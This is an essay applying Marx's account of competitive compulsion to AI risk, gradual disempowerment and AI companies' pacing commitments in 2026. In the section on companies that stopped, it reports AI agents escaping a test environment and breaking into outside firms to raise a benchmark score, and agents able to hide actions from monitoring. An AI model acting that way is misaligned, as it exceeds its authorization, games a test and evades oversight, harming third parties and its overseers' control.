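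Critch replied that ignoring human values might give a large advantage during the early years of automation. A country that let its companies drop human oversight could pull ahead of a rival before either government saw a reason to negotiate, and the rival would then copy it. This is plausible, but the disagreement depends almost entirely on the size of the advantage, which he did not estimate.

Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, thought that governments would step in. The United States and its allies produced more than $40 trillion a year at the time, and China more than $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown and pay for it. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die. Shulman compared the leaders' motive for acting to the one that has kept them from nuclear war.

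Critch was less confident. His personal estimates were a 10% or more chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI. Shulman's advisers could tell each government about the danger, but a government that distrusted its rival would still need a way to check that its rival had slowed down too.

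The stories also assume that companies quickly adopt the most efficient method, as one reviewer of the post complained. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The wide gaps in productivity between American plants support this criticism. Critch had partly conceded the point by mentioning that competitive pressures probably differ between industries. But slow adoption protects people only if they use the time to address the problem.

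Another reader thought Critch had drawn attention away from the main danger, AI systems with bad goals of their own. Critch had written that the agent-agnostic and agent-focused views are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. Asked about priorities, he said he wanted more people to work on how companies and countries could strike bargains, but did not want alignment researchers to change jobs. This answer is sensible, but it doesn't settle which problem is worse.

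### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest argument of this kind so far. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, think and fight. They expected that as AI takes over these tasks, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if nobody intends this. Their argument does not assume a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by machines.

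A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages needs people who are healthy, educated and willing to work, but one funded by oil can neglect them with less harm to itself. Kulveit and his colleagues feared that income from AI could put every government in the oil state's position. The economic and political effects would also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

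Readers of Marx will find much of this familiar. The Lancashire strikers of 1842 could stop the mills because the mills could not run without them, and Fred Block explained that governments defer to business because they need investment. But *Gradual Disempowerment* builds its case mainly on economics, political science and earlier work on AI risk, and does not depend on Marx's theory of surplus value. Unlike Critch's post, it argues that people lose power mainly because they are no longer useful, which brings it much closer to Marx's concerns.

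Usefulness and power are linked, but only loosely. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but can vote. This suggests that political rights can protect people whom employers do not need. But pensioners were once workers themselves, have relatives who pay taxes, and live in countries where most adults work. No country has yet tested what happens to voting rights when almost nobody's work is needed.

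Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised Kosoy and Christiano's objections again in the discussion that followed. He thought that if each AI reliably did what its user wanted, gradual disempowerment would not threaten humanity's existence. People could ask their AI systems what would happen under different forms of government and avoid those that would leave them powerless. The reply was that AI systems would probably serve companies and states, which are much less aligned with people than they seem. Greenblatt accepted that an AI devoted to an organization's mission, even a charity's, could be dangerous. The disagreement is therefore partly about who gives the AI its instructions.

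A later reply to worries of this kind cited *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, in which American and Chinese AI systems design a third one to enforce a treaty between them. According to the reply, if superintelligent machines can do this, competition need not destroy what people value. But the treaty helps people only if the systems that negotiate it act on people's behalf. Posts such as *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* were still linking to Critch in 2026.

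Greenblatt's honest advisers would remove one possible cause of disaster, that people fail to see it coming. The Staffordshire potters already saw the harm they were doing and still did not think they could stop it by agreement among themselves. Parliament was able to help because it did not depend on the potteries for most of its revenue and could send an inspector to any works that broke the law.

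## Whether competition compels AI companies

Like the potters who petitioned Parliament, some people who run AI companies say they want their whole industry to go more slowly. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, Google and others to build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

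If Marx's argument applies to AI companies, a company that holds back alone will fall behind, and will then hold back for less time or not at all. Its leaders will then ask for rules that bind their rivals too. If its founders gave it unusual owners so that it could put something ahead of profit, it will come to resemble an ordinary company, because it needs as much capital as its rivals do, and investors want ordinary terms. These effects should be weaker in a company with a long lead or patient backers.

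### Unusual owners

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. A restructuring completed in October 2025 replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had said it might cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

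OpenAI needed huge sums to keep up with its rivals, and investors wanted the limits on their returns removed. This fits Marx's prediction well, although the non-profit's control of the board is still unusual.

Anthropic's history fits less well. It sold shares to the public in November 2026 without giving the buyers control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, explains that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares earn nothing, elects most of the directors. The trust is more unusual than the founders' share, because founders of other technology companies, including Google and Meta, also kept control through special shares. It is also less secure, because Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule it.

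### From promises to requests for common rules

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what Marx's argument predicts, since only a company with a long lead can stop without falling behind.

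Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was advocating a pause, but only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI supported the aim in a company statement (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees' statement is weaker evidence than the potters' petition because the signers asked only for the means to slow down later.

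Amodei's September plan separated the steps a company could take alone from those that required coordination. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Amodei wrote that limiting the pace of progress required coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually among governments. He added that some coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because of the American law against cartels. Marx's argument would lead us to expect this division, since an evaluator costs a rich company little, but a company that slowed down could lose its lead.

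In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz reports that the company's main plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. This is close to Marx's claim that a capitalist must keep extending his capital to preserve it. But companies list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers cannot tell from the warning how near Anthropic thinks the danger is.

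### Companies that stopped anyway

OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced it had stopped part of its training for two weeks.

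OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

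These decisions delayed OpenAI, so competition did not make stopping impossible. But Marx's mechanism works against restraint that costs an owner more than it brings him, and OpenAI's pauses may have saved it more than they cost, just as a mill owner may save money by stopping his engine when the boiler leaks. A model that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

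Anthropic's handling of a model called Mythos is a better counterexample. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay could have helped a rival. But by Amodei's account Anthropic was ahead and could give up part of its lead, much as Marx's pioneer could give up part of his extra surplus to shorten the working day.

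### What changed after October

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of building it, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic had used the time to help find and fix over 18,000 security problems, and that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay counts against Marx's prediction more than OpenAI's pauses do, because no accident forced it. It also went further than Anthropic's position in June, when the company made a pause depend on its rivals.

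Critics doubt that Anthropic lost much by the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date, and that Anthropic released two models ten days before its shares began trading. Rivals do not seem to have waited for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, counts four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

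Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and considered a case in which AI systems needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and 60- to 90-day waits add up to between a year and a year and a half. If leading companies are only a few months apart, one of them could wait 12 weeks alone and remain competitive, but it could hardly wait a year. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since research can continue with older models during each wait.

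The gap between 14 days and 60 days is some of the best evidence for Marx's mechanism, because the same person proposed both at the same time. He asked everyone to adopt at least four times as much restraint as he would adopt alone.

Competition has also limited the evaluators' work. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has examined both companies. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. That property is valuable largely because rivals could use it.

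Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom but thinks it can also drive a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure is real because skilled researchers are scarce and a company that loses them falls behind. It should spread practices that hinder a company less than the recruits they attract help it, such as letting in evaluators. It is much less likely to make companies accept a delay that lets a rival release a better model first.

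### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

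More than two months later, the accord had produced little visible change. The companies met officials on 3 December and only then set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then too. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, so those promises can't be credited to it. Any effect would be clearer at companies that had promised less, such as Meta and SpaceX.

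Even if every company complied fully, the race would continue much as before, because the accord doesn't limit how fast a company trains its next model. Like the early factory laws, it also has no means of enforcement.

### Founders' ambition

Perhaps the people in charge simply want to build the technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes this and keeps building AI might think that less careful people would build it if he stopped, but he might also want very badly to build it himself.

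Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" fits Marx's account, because the obstacle is what other people would do. But Amodei also said that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely, and these reasons would apply even without rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody, and suspects he would not.

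Marx's claim that competition compels capitalists could be tested at a company with a long, secure lead. If its leaders still developed AI as fast as they could, competition would not explain their speed. At Anthropic, shareholder pressure would not explain it either, because shareholders do not have the votes to dismiss the founders. A change of leader could also test the claim. If a cautious successor took over and the pace stayed the same, that would support Marx.

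### Investors' expectations

Investors can put pressure on a company long before its rivals threaten to ruin it, as Robert Owen's partners did. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026, and held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

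If the whole payment were a new cost and revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would lose about $7.5 billion a quarter, and its reserves would last for more than four years. Its other computing contracts would shorten this considerably, but it is still in far less danger than Marx's hold-out. Anthropic can easily survive a six-week delay, but it cannot stop growing for long, because it ordered computers expecting to grow. Marx described the same trap in *Wage Labour and Capital*, where the capitalists had bought factory machines.

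Customers react quickly when a company falls behind. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on models that users disliked and on OpenAI's impressive new model. But Anthropic's revenue was still 45% higher than three months earlier, so the slowdown did not endanger the company.

Knowing why a delay ended would help to separate the two pressures. If Anthropic cut one short because customers were leaving, while its share price and borrowing costs held steady, Marx's mechanism would be at work. If customers stayed and the company hurried because its shares had fallen, investors' expectations would be the better explanation. The shares' rise of about 8% in early trading on 30 November does not settle the question, because index funds had to buy them that day, according to Tech Trenches.

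### Rivalry between states

Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a slowdown should not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Tony Cliff explained Soviet investment in a similar way.

The size of the companies' leads makes it possible to distinguish the explanations. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. If it alone slows down by three months, it falls a month behind the American rival. If every American company slows down by three months, it keeps its place among them and they all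 stay ahead of China.

A company worried mainly about American rivals should therefore refuse to delay alone but accept a joint delay. A company that refused both would be acting out of fear of China or out of ambition. Amodei's proposals match the first pattern, but nobody has yet offered the companies a binding joint delay.

### Self-serving appeals to competition

A company may blame competition for its conduct, or ask for common rules, because it expects to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Tech Trenches adds that a rich company can easily afford evaluators and waiting periods, while a smaller one trying to reach the frontier would have far less money to pay for them. Marvel made a similar argument about the steam-powered mills that supported factory regulation.

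One check is whether a company asks for the same law in private as in public. According to Tech Trenches, *Politico* reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. Two days later an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state law, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. The draft supports the suspicion of self-interest, though a company might also ask for a modest law because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger.

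Self-interest and Marx's mechanism both predict that a company that is ahead will ask for common rules, since these would protect its lead and relieve the pressure on it. If it wanted the rules to preserve its lead, it should lose interest in them once it falls behind, because a limit on the pace of development would make it harder to catch up, whereas a company that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals would keep asking.
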